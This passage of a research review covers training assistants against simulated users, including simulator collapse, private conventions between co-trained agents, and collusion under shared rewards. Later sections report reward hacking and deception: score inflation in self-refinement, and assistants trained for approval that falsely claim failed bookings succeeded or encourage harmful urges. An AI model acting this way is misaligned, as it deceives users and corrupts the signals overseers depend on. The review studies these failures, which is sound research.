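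|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, template sentences | 97.5% | 78.9% | 81.4% |
| Rules, human sentences | 90.0% | 94.3% | 90.6% |
| Rules, generated sentences | 95.0% | 86.8% | 90.4% |
| Learned, template sentences | 99.0% | 54.1% | 78.1% |
| Learned, human sentences | 93.5% | 50.0% | 82.3% |
| Learned, decisions and sentences together | 77.0% | 39.9% | 60.7% |

A system's success with its own simulator barely predicted how people would rank it (the rank correlation between the first and last columns of percentages is −0.09). The average for the other five simulators was a much better predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.83 with people's reports. These figures are rough because there were only six systems, but they favour testing with several unfamiliar simulators over the familiar one. The averages were less reliable for estimating the success rate with people. The system trained with the learned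 simulator that used human sentences succeeded in only half of its conversations with unfamiliar simulators, yet people reported that it solved 82.3% of their problems.

The simulators in the first two rows made decisions by the same rules, but one used template sentences and the other used human sentences, so comparing them isolates the effect of wording. The system trained on template sentences succeeded in 97.5% of conversations with the template simulator but only 54.0% with the simulator that used human sentences. The system trained on human sentences still succeeded in 96.0% of conversations with the template simulator.

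Variety in what the simulated users did explains the results better than variety in their words. Shi and colleagues conclude that the second simulator was the best training partner because its language was more varied, with 383 different words compared with 180 for the templates. But the simulator with generated sentences used only 159, and the system trained with it did just as well with people. The learned simulators mostly followed the most common paths through the human conversations and seldom asked whether anything else was available. The rule-based simulators had a rule for asking this, so the systems trained with them had already been trained to answer when real people asked.

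A simulator can produce convincing conversations without being useful for training. Ten volunteers who read the simulated conversations gave the highest overall rating to the learned simulator with template sentences, but the system trained with it ranked second to last when tested with people.

### Why a typical user makes a narrow assistant

Language models can word a request in many ways, but they tend to give similar answers when given the same prompt repeatedly. This tendency is called *mode collapse*, after the mode of a distribution, its most probable value. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) traces much of it to the human ratings used to train assistants. People comparing two equally good answers tend to favour the one that feels more familiar, and training on these ratings pushes the model towards typical text.

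In *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough*, Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) use the term *simulator collapse* for what happens when an assistant trains against a single mode-collapsed simulator. The assistant settles on a few strategies that work on the simulator's usual behaviour but work poorly on other simulators and on real people.

An invented example shows how. An assistant asks people to give to a charity. Half of real people want to know how the charity spends its money, and the other half have different objections, such as having donated elsewhere. The simulated donor asks about spending in 90% of conversations. After training, the assistant persuades 90% of those who ask about spending and 20% of everyone else. Its success rate is

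0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83 in training

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55 with real people

In the covariance formula, conversations about spending have a weight of 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 and the rest have a weight of 5. High rewards are concentrated in the conversations with the lower weight, and the covariance is 0.28.

The simulator also affects how much the assistant can learn about the other objections. Suppose the training algorithm compares attempts at each task in groups of eight. With this simulator, all eight donors ask about spending in 43% of groups (0.9⁸), so the assistant practices nothing else in those groups. With realistic donors, this would happen in 0.4% of groups. Each update also strengthens the approach that suits the usual donor, so the assistant tries other approaches less often. Yu and colleagues report that the assistant's strategies become less varied when it trains with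 one simulator. Once the assistant stops trying a strategy, training can't reward it, even if a donor appears on whom it would work.

Yu and colleagues propose two remedies. One keeps the existing simulator's weights frozen and varies its behaviour with the prompting method from *Verbalized Sampling*. The developer asks the model for several possible next messages from the user, with a probability for each, and draws one at random. This works because a model tends to give the most typical answer, which is a particular joke when it is asked for one joke but a varied list when it is asked for five with probabilities. The probabilities are still the model's guesses about people, so the simulated users become more varied but not necessarily more realistic. The Carnegie Mellon researchers found that telling GPT-5-mini to vary its tone and push back made it less like real customers overall.

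The other remedy is to co-train the assistant with a population of simulators. Their weights also change, so the assistant can't overfit to any one of them.

The experiments used three benchmarks: Persuasion for Good, in which one speaker tries to persuade another to donate; τ²-bench, a customer-service test; and CooperBench, a test of cooperation. Verbalized Sampling raised success with held-out simulators by up to 9%, and co-training by up to 14%, compared with training against one simulator. A study with real users found a similar gain, so the evidence is stronger than it would be from simulators alone.

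Verbalized Sampling keeps the same number of simulators and the same weights, so its gain supports the claim that variety itself helps. Co-training has a larger gain, but it both adds partners and lets them adapt, so the gain could come from either change. Some kinds of variety seem to help little. For example, Suh and colleagues gave their prompted simulator randomly chosen manners, which barely improved the assistant trained with it.

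### When three simulators did worse than one

The obvious way to add variety is to use several ready-made models as users, but IB-RL seems to contradict Yu and colleagues on this. Its agent, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, had to phone people who had shown interest in a car and get permission to add them on WeChat, a Chinese messaging service. After teaching the agent to imitate real sales calls, Wang, Cai and colleagues trained versions of it with different frozen customer models. They tested each version on 500 customer profiles played by GPT-5.5, with three calls per profile. The table gives the share of profiles with at least one successful call and the average success rate per call, calculated from the paper's figures.

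| Frozen customer used in training | At least one success in three calls | Success per call |
|---|---|---|
| None, imitation of real calls only | 62.8% | 29.9% |
| A Qwen model fine-tuned on real calls | 78.8% | 42.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.6% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 or Qwen-3.5-122B, chosen at random for each task | 64.2% | 31.5% |

Training with the pool of three customers barely improved the agent over its starting point. The paper argues that what the agent learned from the other two customers interfered with what it learned from DeepSeek. As evidence, it reports that the agent's average reward during training was 0.41 from DeepSeek, 0.34 from GLM-5.2 and 0.33 from the larger Qwen model. But these figures could also mean that DeepSeek was the easiest customer to persuade.

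The comparison also needs two agents that no one trained, one with GLM-5.2 as its only customer and one with the larger Qwen model as its only customer. The paper states that the pool did worse than all three agents trained with a single customer, but its results include only two such agents of this size, and of their two customers only DeepSeek is in the pool. If GLM-5.2 and the larger Qwen model are poor training partners, the result shows that adding bad simulators to a good one does harm, not that variety does.

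The disagreement with Yu and colleagues is narrower than it looks, because their population of simulators kept learning, while the pool in IB-RL was frozen. Both papers also found that co-training beat training with one frozen simulator, and Wang, Cai and colleagues' co-trained agent reached 89.6% on the same test. It is still unclear why a frozen simulator with more varied replies helped in one paper and a set of three frozen simulators didn't in the other.

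Part of the answer may be that three assistant models are less varied than they sound. Mehri and colleagues found that many simulators behave alike, and that a mix of two of the best was only slightly closer to real users. A pool of three collapsed simulators may provide three sets of habits to learn but omit most of what real customers do. Verbalized Sampling draws less typical replies from a single model, which could cover more of that behavior.

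The number of partners may matter too. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* describes training with a population of partners as a proven way to prepare agents for unfamiliar ones in cooperative games. It notes that most methods use small populations because large ones take a lot of computation, and argues that larger populations would bring further gains. An agent can learn a separate trick for each of three partners, but with a hundred it may be easier to learn something that works on all of them. Nobody has yet shown whether this change happens in conversations, or how many partners it would take.

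A mixed set of users is also harder to learn from, especially for a small model. Each customer in the pool took part in about 3,950 training conversations, a third of the total, so the agent had less practice with each one than it would have had in an equally long run with a single customer. Bao and colleagues saw a similar problem when they mixed customers who gave complete replies with customers whose replies had gaps. On booking tasks, the mixture lowered their 2-billion-parameter agent's success rate from 74.9% to 64.0% with complete replies and from 63.7% to 52.0% when 40% of the sentences were hidden. Their 4-billion-parameter agent did slightly better with the mixture in both tests, but by less than the variation between training runs.

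In IB-RL, DeepSeek was the better training partner for the 9-billion-parameter sales agent but the worse one for a 4-billion-parameter version. The smaller agent succeeded on 22.4% of profiles after training with DeepSeek, compared with 37.2% after training with a fine-tuned Qwen customer. It had started at only 4.8%. If it rarely persuaded DeepSeek, it had few successes to learn from, and it would have learned less from a demanding customer than from an easier one.

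The choice of test user could also have affected the ranking. GPT-5.5 played every customer in the sales test, following written rules for how its willingness, trust and patience should rise and fall. People checked 200 of the transcripts but took no part in the calls. If GPT-5.5 responds to a sales pitch much as DeepSeek does, an agent that had practised only with DeepSeek would have an advantage in the test that it might not have with real customers. In the restaurant study, testing with only one of the simulators would also have led to choosing the wrong system. With the learned simulator that used human sentences, the system trained on learned behaviour and templates scored slightly higher than the one trained on rules and generated sentences, by 97.5% to 96.5%, although people found the second much more helpful.

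To separate these explanations, researchers could train one agent with each simulated customer alone and another with the whole pool, giving the pool-trained agent as many conversations with each customer as each single-customer agent had with its own. If the pool-trained agent did worse than the worst single-customer agent, interference would be the likely cause. If it scored between the worst and the best, the choice of customers would explain the result. Researchers could also add Verbalized Sampling to one simulated customer to see whether varied replies from one model help more than several models with fixed habits. That test would need people, or at least several simulators the agents didn't train with, to play the customers.

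## Private conventions and collusion when both sides are trained

A user simulator that learns, unlike a frozen one, can change to suit the assistant. The two may then raise their reward by adapting to each other without getting better at the task.

### A game with two codes

Suppose a customer wants either a refund or an exchange, with equal probability, and can only show a red light or a green one. The assistant sees the light and issues a refund or an exchange. Both sides receive 1 if the customer gets the right one and 0 otherwise. Let *p* be the probability that the customer uses red for a refund and green for an exchange, and *q* the probability that the assistant reads the lights that way. The average reward is

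*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

At first the lights mean nothing, so *p*, *q* and the reward are all 0.5. The slope of the reward is 2*p* − 1 with respect to *q*, and 2*q* − 1 with respect to *p*. If chance moves *p* up to 0.51, the assistant gains by raising *q*, and once *q* is above 0.5 the customer gains by raising *p*. Both climb to 1, red comes to mean refund, and the reward reaches its maximum of 1.0. If chance had moved *p* down to 0.49, both would have fallen to 0 and red would have come to mean exchange, with the same reward.

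If the customer comes from one training run and the assistant from another, they use the same code only half the time, so their average score is 0.5, no better than guessing. With *n* possible requests and *n* signals, there are *n*! perfect codes, and the average score between separate runs falls to 1/*n*.

A frozen customer prevents this. If *p* stays at 0.9 because nine in ten real customers use red for a refund, the slope for *q* is always positive and the assistant can only learn the usual meaning. Ordinary words give some of the same protection even when both sides learn, because training starts close to the usual meaning of a word like "refund". A private code can form more easily where English leaves the meaning open. For example, one pair might use "can you sort this out?" for refunds and another pair might use it for exchanges.

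*Collusion* here means that both sides settle on behaviour that raises their reward without doing the task better. It doesn't imply intent. The usual sign is a gap:

gap = score within the trained pair − score with other partners

In the game, the gap is 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5. All the partners are equally able, so the whole gap comes from the codes. Elsewhere, as with a frozen simulator, a gap can also appear because the other partners are harder to deal with. Testing with partners from separate runs can also miss a fault they all share, so the test also needs people or models from outside the training.

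### Drift in models that start with English

The first well-known report of this problem in negotiation is one sentence in *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017). The researchers trained small networks to imitate people in 5,808 negotiations, in which two players divided books, hats and balls. Each player had private values for the items, and both scored zero if they recorded different deals. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to improve one network against a frozen copy of the imitation model. They froze the copy because updating both sides "led to divergence from human language", but they give no measurement or example.

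The frozen partner, an imitation model, kept the language closer to English, but the agent still overfitted to that partner. The trained agent reached a deal in 89.9% of negotiations with the imitation model but only 67.3% with people, compared with 76.5% with people for the agent that only imitated. Training lowered the average score with people from 4.7 to 4.3 out of 10, with failed negotiations counted as zero. Agents trained or programmed to seek a high score tended to repeat the same demand in different words. This worked on the imitation model, but people often preferred to end without a deal and score nothing.

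Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, trained two separate networks together: a speaker that described one of two cartoon scenes, and a listener that had to pick out the scene described. People later took the listener's place. The table gives the accuracy on pairs of similar scenes.

| Speaker | With the listener it trained with | With people |
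|---|---|---|
| Learned from the reward alone, no English | 98% | 50% |
| Learned from human captions alone | 77% | 78% |
| Learned from captions and the reward together | 94% | 71% |
| Wrote captions with a frozen model, used the reward only to choose among them | 83% | 86% |

As in the game with the lights, the first speaker's messages worked almost perfectly with its partner but were useless to people. The third speaker knew English, and its partner understood it much better than the second speaker's did, but people did worse with it than with the speaker that had never practised the task.

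Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three kinds of *language drift*, in which a model's language moves away from human use. Structural drift damages the grammar, as when one speaker produced "camping camping". Semantic drift changes what words refer to, as when a speaker used "tree" for the ground. In pragmatic drift, the sentence is good English and true, but the trained listener infers something from it that a person would not.

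To study pragmatic drift alone, the researchers made the speaker choose from captions that people had written. As the reward trained more of the two agents, the listener's accuracy rose and people's accuracy fell. When the reward trained only the part of the speaker that chose the caption, the listener was right 88% of the time and people 92%. When it also trained the speaker's image-recognition network, the figures were 92% and 90%. When it trained both agents' image-recognition networks, they were 96% and 88%.

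In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. A person could only guess which picture was meant, but the trained listener picked the right one. The phrase may have come to mean that Mike's hat was yellow, or even that the picture was darker. Checking such messages for bad English would not reveal a change in meaning like this.

Freezing the listener only partly solved the problem. The researchers retrained four speakers with a listener that had learned from human captions and no longer changed. Three of the speakers then improved by 1 to 6 points with people, but one got 3 points worse.

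All these networks were small by current standards. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) reports drift in modern language models trained by reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. When the task was new to the model, its language moved further from the original than it did under imitation. Copies of one model trained from different random seeds also became less legible to each other, much like the pairs with different codes. But each model was reasoning alone, not talking to a partner. Refund requests are also familiar to a language model, so training on them should cause less drift.

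### Conventions in what agents do

A convention can also consist of actions. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) used a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it. Agents trained in self-play scored very well with themselves and much worse with a model that imitated human players. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents usually relied on everyone going round in one direction, and when a person went the other way, they kept colliding until the person moved. In a kitchen with two pots, the agents used only one and waited there for soup while the person filled the other.

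The researchers then recruited 60 people and paired each with one type of agent. An agent trained with a frozen imitation of human players scored significantly higher with them than the self-play agents did. The difference was smaller than in simulation, and Carroll and colleagues attributed this to people learning how the agent behaved and working around it. A customer who contacts a shop once about a kettle has much less opportunity to adapt.

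Carroll and colleagues also considered whether the imitation model helped only because its erratic behavior led the agent into more varied situations. They thought this unlikely, but suggested that agents trained on many different kitchens might have to learn habits closer to human ones. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) takes up this idea by varying both the partners and the surroundings, and reports better coordination than earlier methods, including in a test with 73 people.

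### One reward for both sides

Developers accept the risk of private conventions because training both sides has advantages. In *Self-Distilled Reinforcement Learning for Co-Evolving Agentic Recommender Systems*, the recommender did worse on every dataset when the researchers left the simulated user untrained. The simulated user also did worse when the recommender didn't learn alongside it. Those tests don't show whether the recommender's gain extends to people.

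The most detailed test of co-training in conversation is IB-RL (Isolated Bilateral Reinforcement Learning). Wang, Cai and colleagues trained a salesperson and a customer as separate Qwen models of the same size, both first trained to imitate real calls about cars. DeepSeek V4 Pro judged the conversations, rewarding the salesperson mainly for getting permission to add the customer on WeChat, and the customer for behaving realistically and deciding rationally. The method compares each model's rewards only with other rewards for the same role, and updates each model only on the words it wrote.

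Two measures kept training stable. The current versions of both models were paired 70% of the time, and otherwise one was paired with an older version of the other. The customer also learned more slowly than the salesperson, with half as many updates and one-tenth the learning rate. When the researchers removed both measures, the salesperson's reward began to collapse after about 25 rounds and its calls turned into repetitive templates. Because they removed both at once, the experiment doesn't show which one matters.

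The researchers also tried giving both models the same reward. GPT-5.5 played the customers in the final test and also checked the salesperson's claims against the information the salesperson had about the enquiry. The table shows results for the 9-billion-parameter models, again counting at least one WeChat contact in three calls as success.

| Training | Success | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
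| Imitation of real calls only | 62.8% | 2.5% |
| Co-training with one shared reward | 38.0% | 23.9% |
| Co-training with separate rewards, compared across both roles | 78.8% | 13.3% |
| Co-training with separate rewards, compared within each role | 89.6% | 8.5% |

The shared reward made the salesperson far worse than it was before any reinforcement learning. Wang, Cai and colleagues attribute this to collusion, in which the two models fell into patterns that inflated their reward without making real sales. This could happen because a customer that shares the reward for a sale can raise it by saying yes. If every call then succeeds equally, the salesperson learns nothing about persuading anyone. Inventing a warranty also doesn't lower its reward, because the customer agrees anyway.

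The paper doesn't report how well the shared-reward pair did with each other, however, so one of the two figures needed to measure the gap is missing. Sharing the reward also meant that the customer was no longer trained only for realism. A customer with a separate reward for buying might have done as much damage. To tell the two causes apart, the researchers would have to train that customer too.

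Two sides can be trained on a shared objective without being rewarded for agreeing. Wu and Hicke, in *Joint Training Optimization*, trained a simulated doctor and patient together to make the patient disclose a chosen amount of information, so a patient that told the doctor everything would miss a low target. Several rounds of training improved on the starting point, but the results are preliminary and noisy.

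In the sales experiment, co-trained salesperson models still made false claims despite the separate rewards. Even the best one made them more than three times as often as the model that only imitated real calls. In the 4-billion-parameter version, co-training raised the success rate from 4.8% to 53.4% and the hallucination rate from 10.3% to 28.6%.

During training, the researchers also tested the salesperson with a fixed customer model that had learned from real calls. The salesperson's success with this customer first rose and then fell. The researchers take the fall as evidence that the salesperson was adapting to its training partner as that partner changed, instead of memorising a fixed one. But the fixed customer imitated real callers, so the fall could also mean that the salesperson and its partner were moving away from how real callers behave. All the customers in these tests were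 models, so nobody knows which explanation is right.

### Partners that did worse with themselves

The same paper includes a negotiation test, based on Lewis and colleagues' game, in which two agents with separate weights and rewards learned together. The table shows how often each agent reached a deal.

| Agent | With its training partner | With a copy of itself | With GLM-5.2 | With DeepSeek V4 Pro |
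|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, co-trained, first agent | 97.4% | 71.9% | 94.8% | 98.4% |
| 9B, co-trained, second agent | 97.4% | 70.6% | 92.9% | 92.7% |
| 9B, trained with a frozen Qwen model | 89.7% | 56.3% | 79.4% | 59.6% |
| 4B, co-trained, first agent | 51.7% | 64.4% | 65.7% | 72.3% |
| 4B, co-trained, second agent | 51.7% | 62.8% | 58.9% | 64.9% |

The larger co-trained agents reached a deal in 97.4% of games with each other but only 71.3%, on average, when each played a copy of itself. Wang, Cai and colleagues attribute the 26-point drop to each agent adapting to its partner's conventions. A private language would be a poor explanation, though, because the same agents averaged 94.7% with two models they had never played before, only 2.7 points below their score with each other.

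A division of roles fits the figures better. When the larger agents made a deal with each other, the second got 81% of the items' total value to it, while the first got only 56%. One seems to have learned to push for more and the other to concede. Two copies of the same negotiator lack these complementary habits, so their negotiations may stall. The smaller agents did worse with their training partner than with either outside model, the opposite of what collusion would produce.

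How an agent negotiates with a copy of itself is therefore an unreliable test of how it will do with people. GLM-5.2, which had no training on this task, reached a deal with itself in 95.2% of games, far more often than DeepSeek did. Negotiations with people would be more informative, but the paper doesn't include any.

### What shared weights could add

In IB-RL, updating the customer does not change the salesperson's weights. If one model plays both roles, an update that changes how it hints as a customer can also change how it understands hints as an assistant.

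In an extreme version of the game with the lights, one dictionary controls both how the model uses the lights and how it reads them, so *p* and *q* are always equal. The reward becomes *p*² + (1 − *p*)², with a slope of 4*p* − 2. That is twice the slope for either side of a separate pair at the same point, and the two sides can never begin with opposite codes. Sharing weights could therefore make a private convention form faster. A real model has different prompts for its two roles, which loosens the connection between them.

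Shared weights could also have effects unrelated to private codes. Practice answering vague complaints might help a model write more realistic ones. But training the model to hold back information as the customer might make it less forthcoming as the assistant.

No experiment described here isolates the effect of sharing weights between a user and an assistant. IB-RL tested a shared reward, but both versions used separate weights. The nearest comparison is in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026), where one agent searches for information and another writes an answer from it. The paper added small sets of trainable weights to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, either one set for both roles or one for each. The shared set performed slightly better early in training, but the separate sets overtook it and the gap kept growing.

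That result suggests that two roles can help each other at first and hinder each other later. It provides little evidence about private conventions, because the searcher and the writer are meant to cooperate and neither has to communicate with an unfamiliar partner. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) and *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) also compare shared with separate weights, but they too study models that cooperate on tasks.

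Researchers could isolate the effect of sharing weights by starting a customer and an assistant from the same model and training them twice on the same tasks with the same rewards, once with shared weights and once with separate ones. They would then test each assistant with its training partner, with customers from other runs, and with people. If shared weights promote private conventions, the assistant trained with them should show a larger drop in performance with unfamiliar partners.

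### Identical copies that improved with people

The strongest evidence against the pessimistic view comes from an experiment with shared weights and real people. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) had two copies of GPT-3.5 play *Deal or No Deal* with separate prompts. After each round of 500 games, they fine-tuned the model to imitate the dialogues of players who had scored above average, then used the new weights for both players in the next round. They ran up to ten rounds, and in the main experiment gave the model no human negotiations to learn from.

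They also changed how far the players' interests agreed. If a player's own items are worth *X* to that player and the partner's are worth *Y* to the partner, the player's reward is

*R* = *X* + λ*Y*

The game is fully cooperative when λ = 1. When λ = 0, it is partly competitive, because each player wants the better share but both need a deal. When λ = −1, one player's gain is the other's loss. The researchers collected 1,175 games between people and models for the first two versions, and paid the human players for every point.

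| | Cooperative, with a copy | Cooperative, with people | Partly competitive, with a copy | Partly competitive, with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before training | 0.7 | 4.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Score after training | 12.1 | 11.6 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| Agreement before training | 6.8% | 32.7% | 6.8% | 13.3% |
| Agreement after ten rounds | 91.0% | 64.0% | 96.4% | 76.5% |

Scores with people rose 2.5-fold in the cooperative game and 6-fold in the partly competitive one. So training a model with copies of itself can make it more useful to people, even though no theorem guarantees this outside zero-sum games.

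The gap between the model's results with its copy and with people also grew. Before training, the model reached more deals with people than with its copy, because people could guide it past its mistakes. Afterwards, its deal rate was 27 points lower with people than with its copy in the cooperative game and 20 points lower in the partly competitive one. Some of these failures were human errors, such as not finishing the model's longest messages. Its cooperative dialogues had become much longer during training, and self-play didn't discourage long messages because a copy has no trouble reading them.

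The model's cooperative score of 11.6 was also a peak, reached before the tenth round. The best possible average in that game is 15, and agreement had fallen to 64.0% after ten rounds, so the average score with people can hardly have been above 9.6 by then. Further self-play had begun to undo the improvement.

Most of the improvement came from completing more games, not from negotiating better. In the partly competitive version, the correlation between the number of training rounds and the score with people was 0.29 across all games, but −0.04 across games that ended in a deal. The original GPT-3.5 often broke the rules, invented items or contradicted what it had just agreed to. According to GPT-4's labels, the share of messages with a false or inconsistent statement fell from 27% to 6% in the partly competitive game and from 24% to 4% in the cooperative one. Lewis and colleagues had found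 the opposite tendency in 2017, when their agents learned to feign interest in worthless items and then "concede" them.

A more capable model has fewer such mistakes to correct, so it may gain less. Liao and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on successful negotiations before starting self-play. When the fine-tuning used 300 human games, the model's score with people rose from 4.8 to 5.7 after two rounds of self-play, then fell to 5.5. When it used cooperative games written by GPT-4, the score rose from 11.0 to 11.7, then fell to 10.5 in the third round. When it used partly competitive games written by GPT-4, the score rose from 4.2 to 5.8, then fell to 3.6.

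The model's language also became less varied in the partly competitive game, where its dialogues grew shorter and its vocabulary shrank. In the cooperative game, its vocabulary stayed steady or grew. The model's English remained intelligible in both games, unlike in earlier work. Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for the model to overfit to itself, or that better language models resist the problem. A language model has also learned from many people's writing, so playing against a copy of itself may be more like playing against a varied population.

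### A private convention in plain English

The strictly competitive version did produce a private convention. At the end of a game, each player submits the items it will take, and the deal is valid if the two lists add up to the whole collection. The trained model learned to submit its partner's share instead of its own.

Suppose two players agree to split three books, with one taking two and the other taking one. If both submit the partner's share instead of their own, the lists still add up to three, so the deal is valid even though each player gets the wrong share. If only the model does this, either both players submit one book or both submit two, and the deal fails. In preliminary games with people, the model failed to reach agreement about 95% of the time.

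Self-play's failure in the only zero-sum version is consistent with the theoretical guarantee for zero-sum games, which concerns only the score. When both players' positions are alike, the value of the game is zero, and a failed deal also gives each player zero. A model that never agrees to a deal therefore meets the guarantee but is useless to a person who wants one.

Liao and colleagues attribute the inverted lists to a shortage of good examples. Few early games ended in a deal, some of those that did had inverted lists, and each round of imitation made inverted lists more common. A convention can therefore begin as a mistake that two copies both happen to make. In a refund conversation, a simulated customer might confirm the wrong order number, and the assistant might make a matching mistake that cancels it out, so that the right order is still refunded.

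### When the model also invents the requests

In negotiation self-play, the researchers still supply the items and their values. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* has one model write the requests as well as answer them. The model is a 3-billion-parameter Llama, which gets a special prompt when it writes requests. Each exchange is a single request and answer, not a conversation.

In the basic method, the two roles have opposite rewards. For a request *q*, the model writes several answers, and a separate reward model rates them. The role that writes the request receives −*V*(*q*), where *V*(*q*) is the average rating, so it is rewarded for finding requests that the model answers badly. The role that answers learns to write answers rated above that average. This removes the incentive to agree on easy requests, but it creates an incentive to write impossible or meaningless ones.

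The researchers report that some runs eventually "degenerate into an adversarial nonsense". The one example they describe concerns the answers rather than the requests. With one reward model, the system learned to answer most requests in Python code, whether or not code was useful. They don't say how many runs degenerated or give an example of a meaningless request, but they say that a penalty for departing from the original model stops the requests from turning into meaningless strings.

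The published requests are readable but grow stranger as training continues. After 500 rounds, one is about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000, another is for a working submarine that can dive to 100 metres using only a 12-litre scuba tank. After 1,500, a third is for a new programming language, with a compiler, in under 1,000 characters. Few people would ask an assistant for either of the last two, but both are likely to lead to answers that get low ratings.

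To prevent the play from degenerating, the researchers added a quality score from a frozen copy of the original model to both roles' rewards. They report that training could then continue indefinitely. This partly shared reward helped, unlike the fully shared one in IB-RL. The roles still competed over the main rating, and they couldn't change the standard for quality between them because the model that scored it was frozen.

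The quality score also rewards the simulated user for a habit that real users often lack, because it gives a point if the request is "clear, specific, and well-structured". When the researchers applied the method to a model they had already trained on existing requests, its win rate against the original Llama model rose from 40.9% to 43.1% on AlpacaEval, a set of test requests, with GPT-4o as the judge. But the model did worse on Koala, the part of the test made up of questions like those people ask chatbots. The researchers think the likely cause is the orderly style of the invented requests.

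## Manipulation when the simulated user's approval is the reward

In some training setups, the simulated customer also supplies the reward, for example by rating the assistant from 1 to 10. Write *x* for what actually happened, such as whether the refund went through, and *b* for what the customer believes and feels when giving the rating:

*R* = rating(*x*, *b*)

The assistant can raise *R* by improving *x*, or by changing *b* alone. Suppose the refund tool returns an error that the customer can't see. The customer gives the assistant a 4 if it reports the error and a 9 if it says the money is on its way. Training then makes the false answer more common. This can happen without any intent to deceive. Unlike collusion under a shared reward, it also doesn't require the customer's cooperation, since the customer is usually a frozen model and gains nothing from a high rating.

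### Why the source of the reward matters

A database check would give both the honest answer and the false one 0, because no refund went through. A judge model could penalise the false answer if it could read the tool's error message. If it read only the conversation, it would have no more information than the customer.

Agents can exploit task checks too. *SpecBench* (2026) includes an earlier study by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues of agents that repeatedly rewrite code to raise a measured score. It reports that in 73.8% of these attempts on one benchmark and 46.8% on another, the measured score rose but performance on the real task did not. A bad check therefore produces bad code, but unlike a reward based on approval, it gives an agent no reason to influence what a person believes.

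### Models that rate their own work

In self-play, the rater may be a copy of the assistant. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had each of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then choose the better of two summaries, one of them its own. If two models judged quality by the same standard, the rates at which each preferred its own summaries to the other's would add up to 1. The totals were above 1, so at least some of the preference was for the model's own text regardless of quality.

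GPT-4 could also pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing, the models' preference for it grew in proportion to their accuracy at recognising it. Whether recognition causes the preference is less certain. Swapping the labels that named each summary's author reversed the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on one collection of articles but had no clear effect on the other. Changing the order of the two summaries also reversed GPT-4's choice in 25% of cases and Llama 2's in 89%.

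This bias may matter less in training than in comparisons between models. GRPO compares several attempts by the same assistant, so if a copy adds one point to everything written in its own style, every attempt gets the point and the advantages stay the same. The bias affects training only when the copy scores some of the assistant's answers higher than others for reasons that people don't share.

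In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one copy of GPT-3.5 edit college application essays written by people, while another copy scored each version and suggested changes. After five rounds, the second copy's scores were far above those of human readers using the same scoring guide. In the last round, the human scores fell while the model's stayed high. The two sets of scores agreed only on grammar and punctuation, which kept improving.

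A third copy of GPT-3.5, which read each version without the earlier exchange, gave scores close to the human ones. The inflation therefore came from the shared history, not simply from using a model as the judge. The gap between model and human scores was clear when the editor and the judge could read the same number of earlier rounds, but not statistically significant when they could read different numbers. GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and people thought the later versions it wrote were better.

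This experiment didn't train the model, so it shows a tendency that training could strengthen. A simulated user that rates an assistant has also read the whole conversation, though its prompt includes a goal that the assistant's prompt doesn't. Nobody has tested whether that difference prevents the inflation. When the result is a document, a developer could have a fresh copy of the model rate it without seeing the conversation.

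### A simulated user that rates every turn

In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, the user simulator writes a private evaluation of the assistant before replying. The evaluation contains a thought about the assistant's last answer, a rating from 1 to 5, a judgment of whether the assistant followed the instructions, and any criticism or praise. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma models on WildChat conversations to which Gemini 3.1 Pro had added these evaluations, so the training ratings are one model's estimates of what the users thought.

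The simulators' ratings had a correlation of 0.38 to 0.40 with those of the real participants in SimulatorArena, depending on the size of the simulator, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for Gemma models that had only a prompt. The simulators' ratings are still a weak guide to the rating a person would give.

The simulated user's ratings nevertheless worked as a reward. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen assistant trained on the ratings of a separate, frozen simulator met 41.4% of the requirements on WildBench. When trained with the same simulator and an outside judge, it met 41.1%, a difference well within the variation between test runs. Leaving out the judge cut the computation by more than half.

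This result is reassuring about usefulness but provides little evidence about manipulation, because WildBench isn't designed to detect it and no people used the assistants. The simulated user's thoughts also covered only what a real user could observe, such as the format of an answer. That makes the simulation more realistic, but it also means that a simulated customer who doesn't know a refund failed can't give a low rating for it.

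### An assistant trained to please

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct as an assistant, with simulated users' approval as the reward. They call users *gameable* if an assistant can use harmful means to get positive feedback from them. In three of the four settings, the same model without this training played the user. In the fourth, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini because Llama did not play the user realistically enough.

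| Setting | Situation | Simulated user | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user describes a harmful urge, such as gambling or theft, and wants support for it | Llama-3-8B | To encourage the urge and leave out its dangers |
| Booking help | The user wants a ticket or reservation, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see | Llama-3-8B | To say the booking succeeded, talk the user out of it, or carry on as if the tool had not run |
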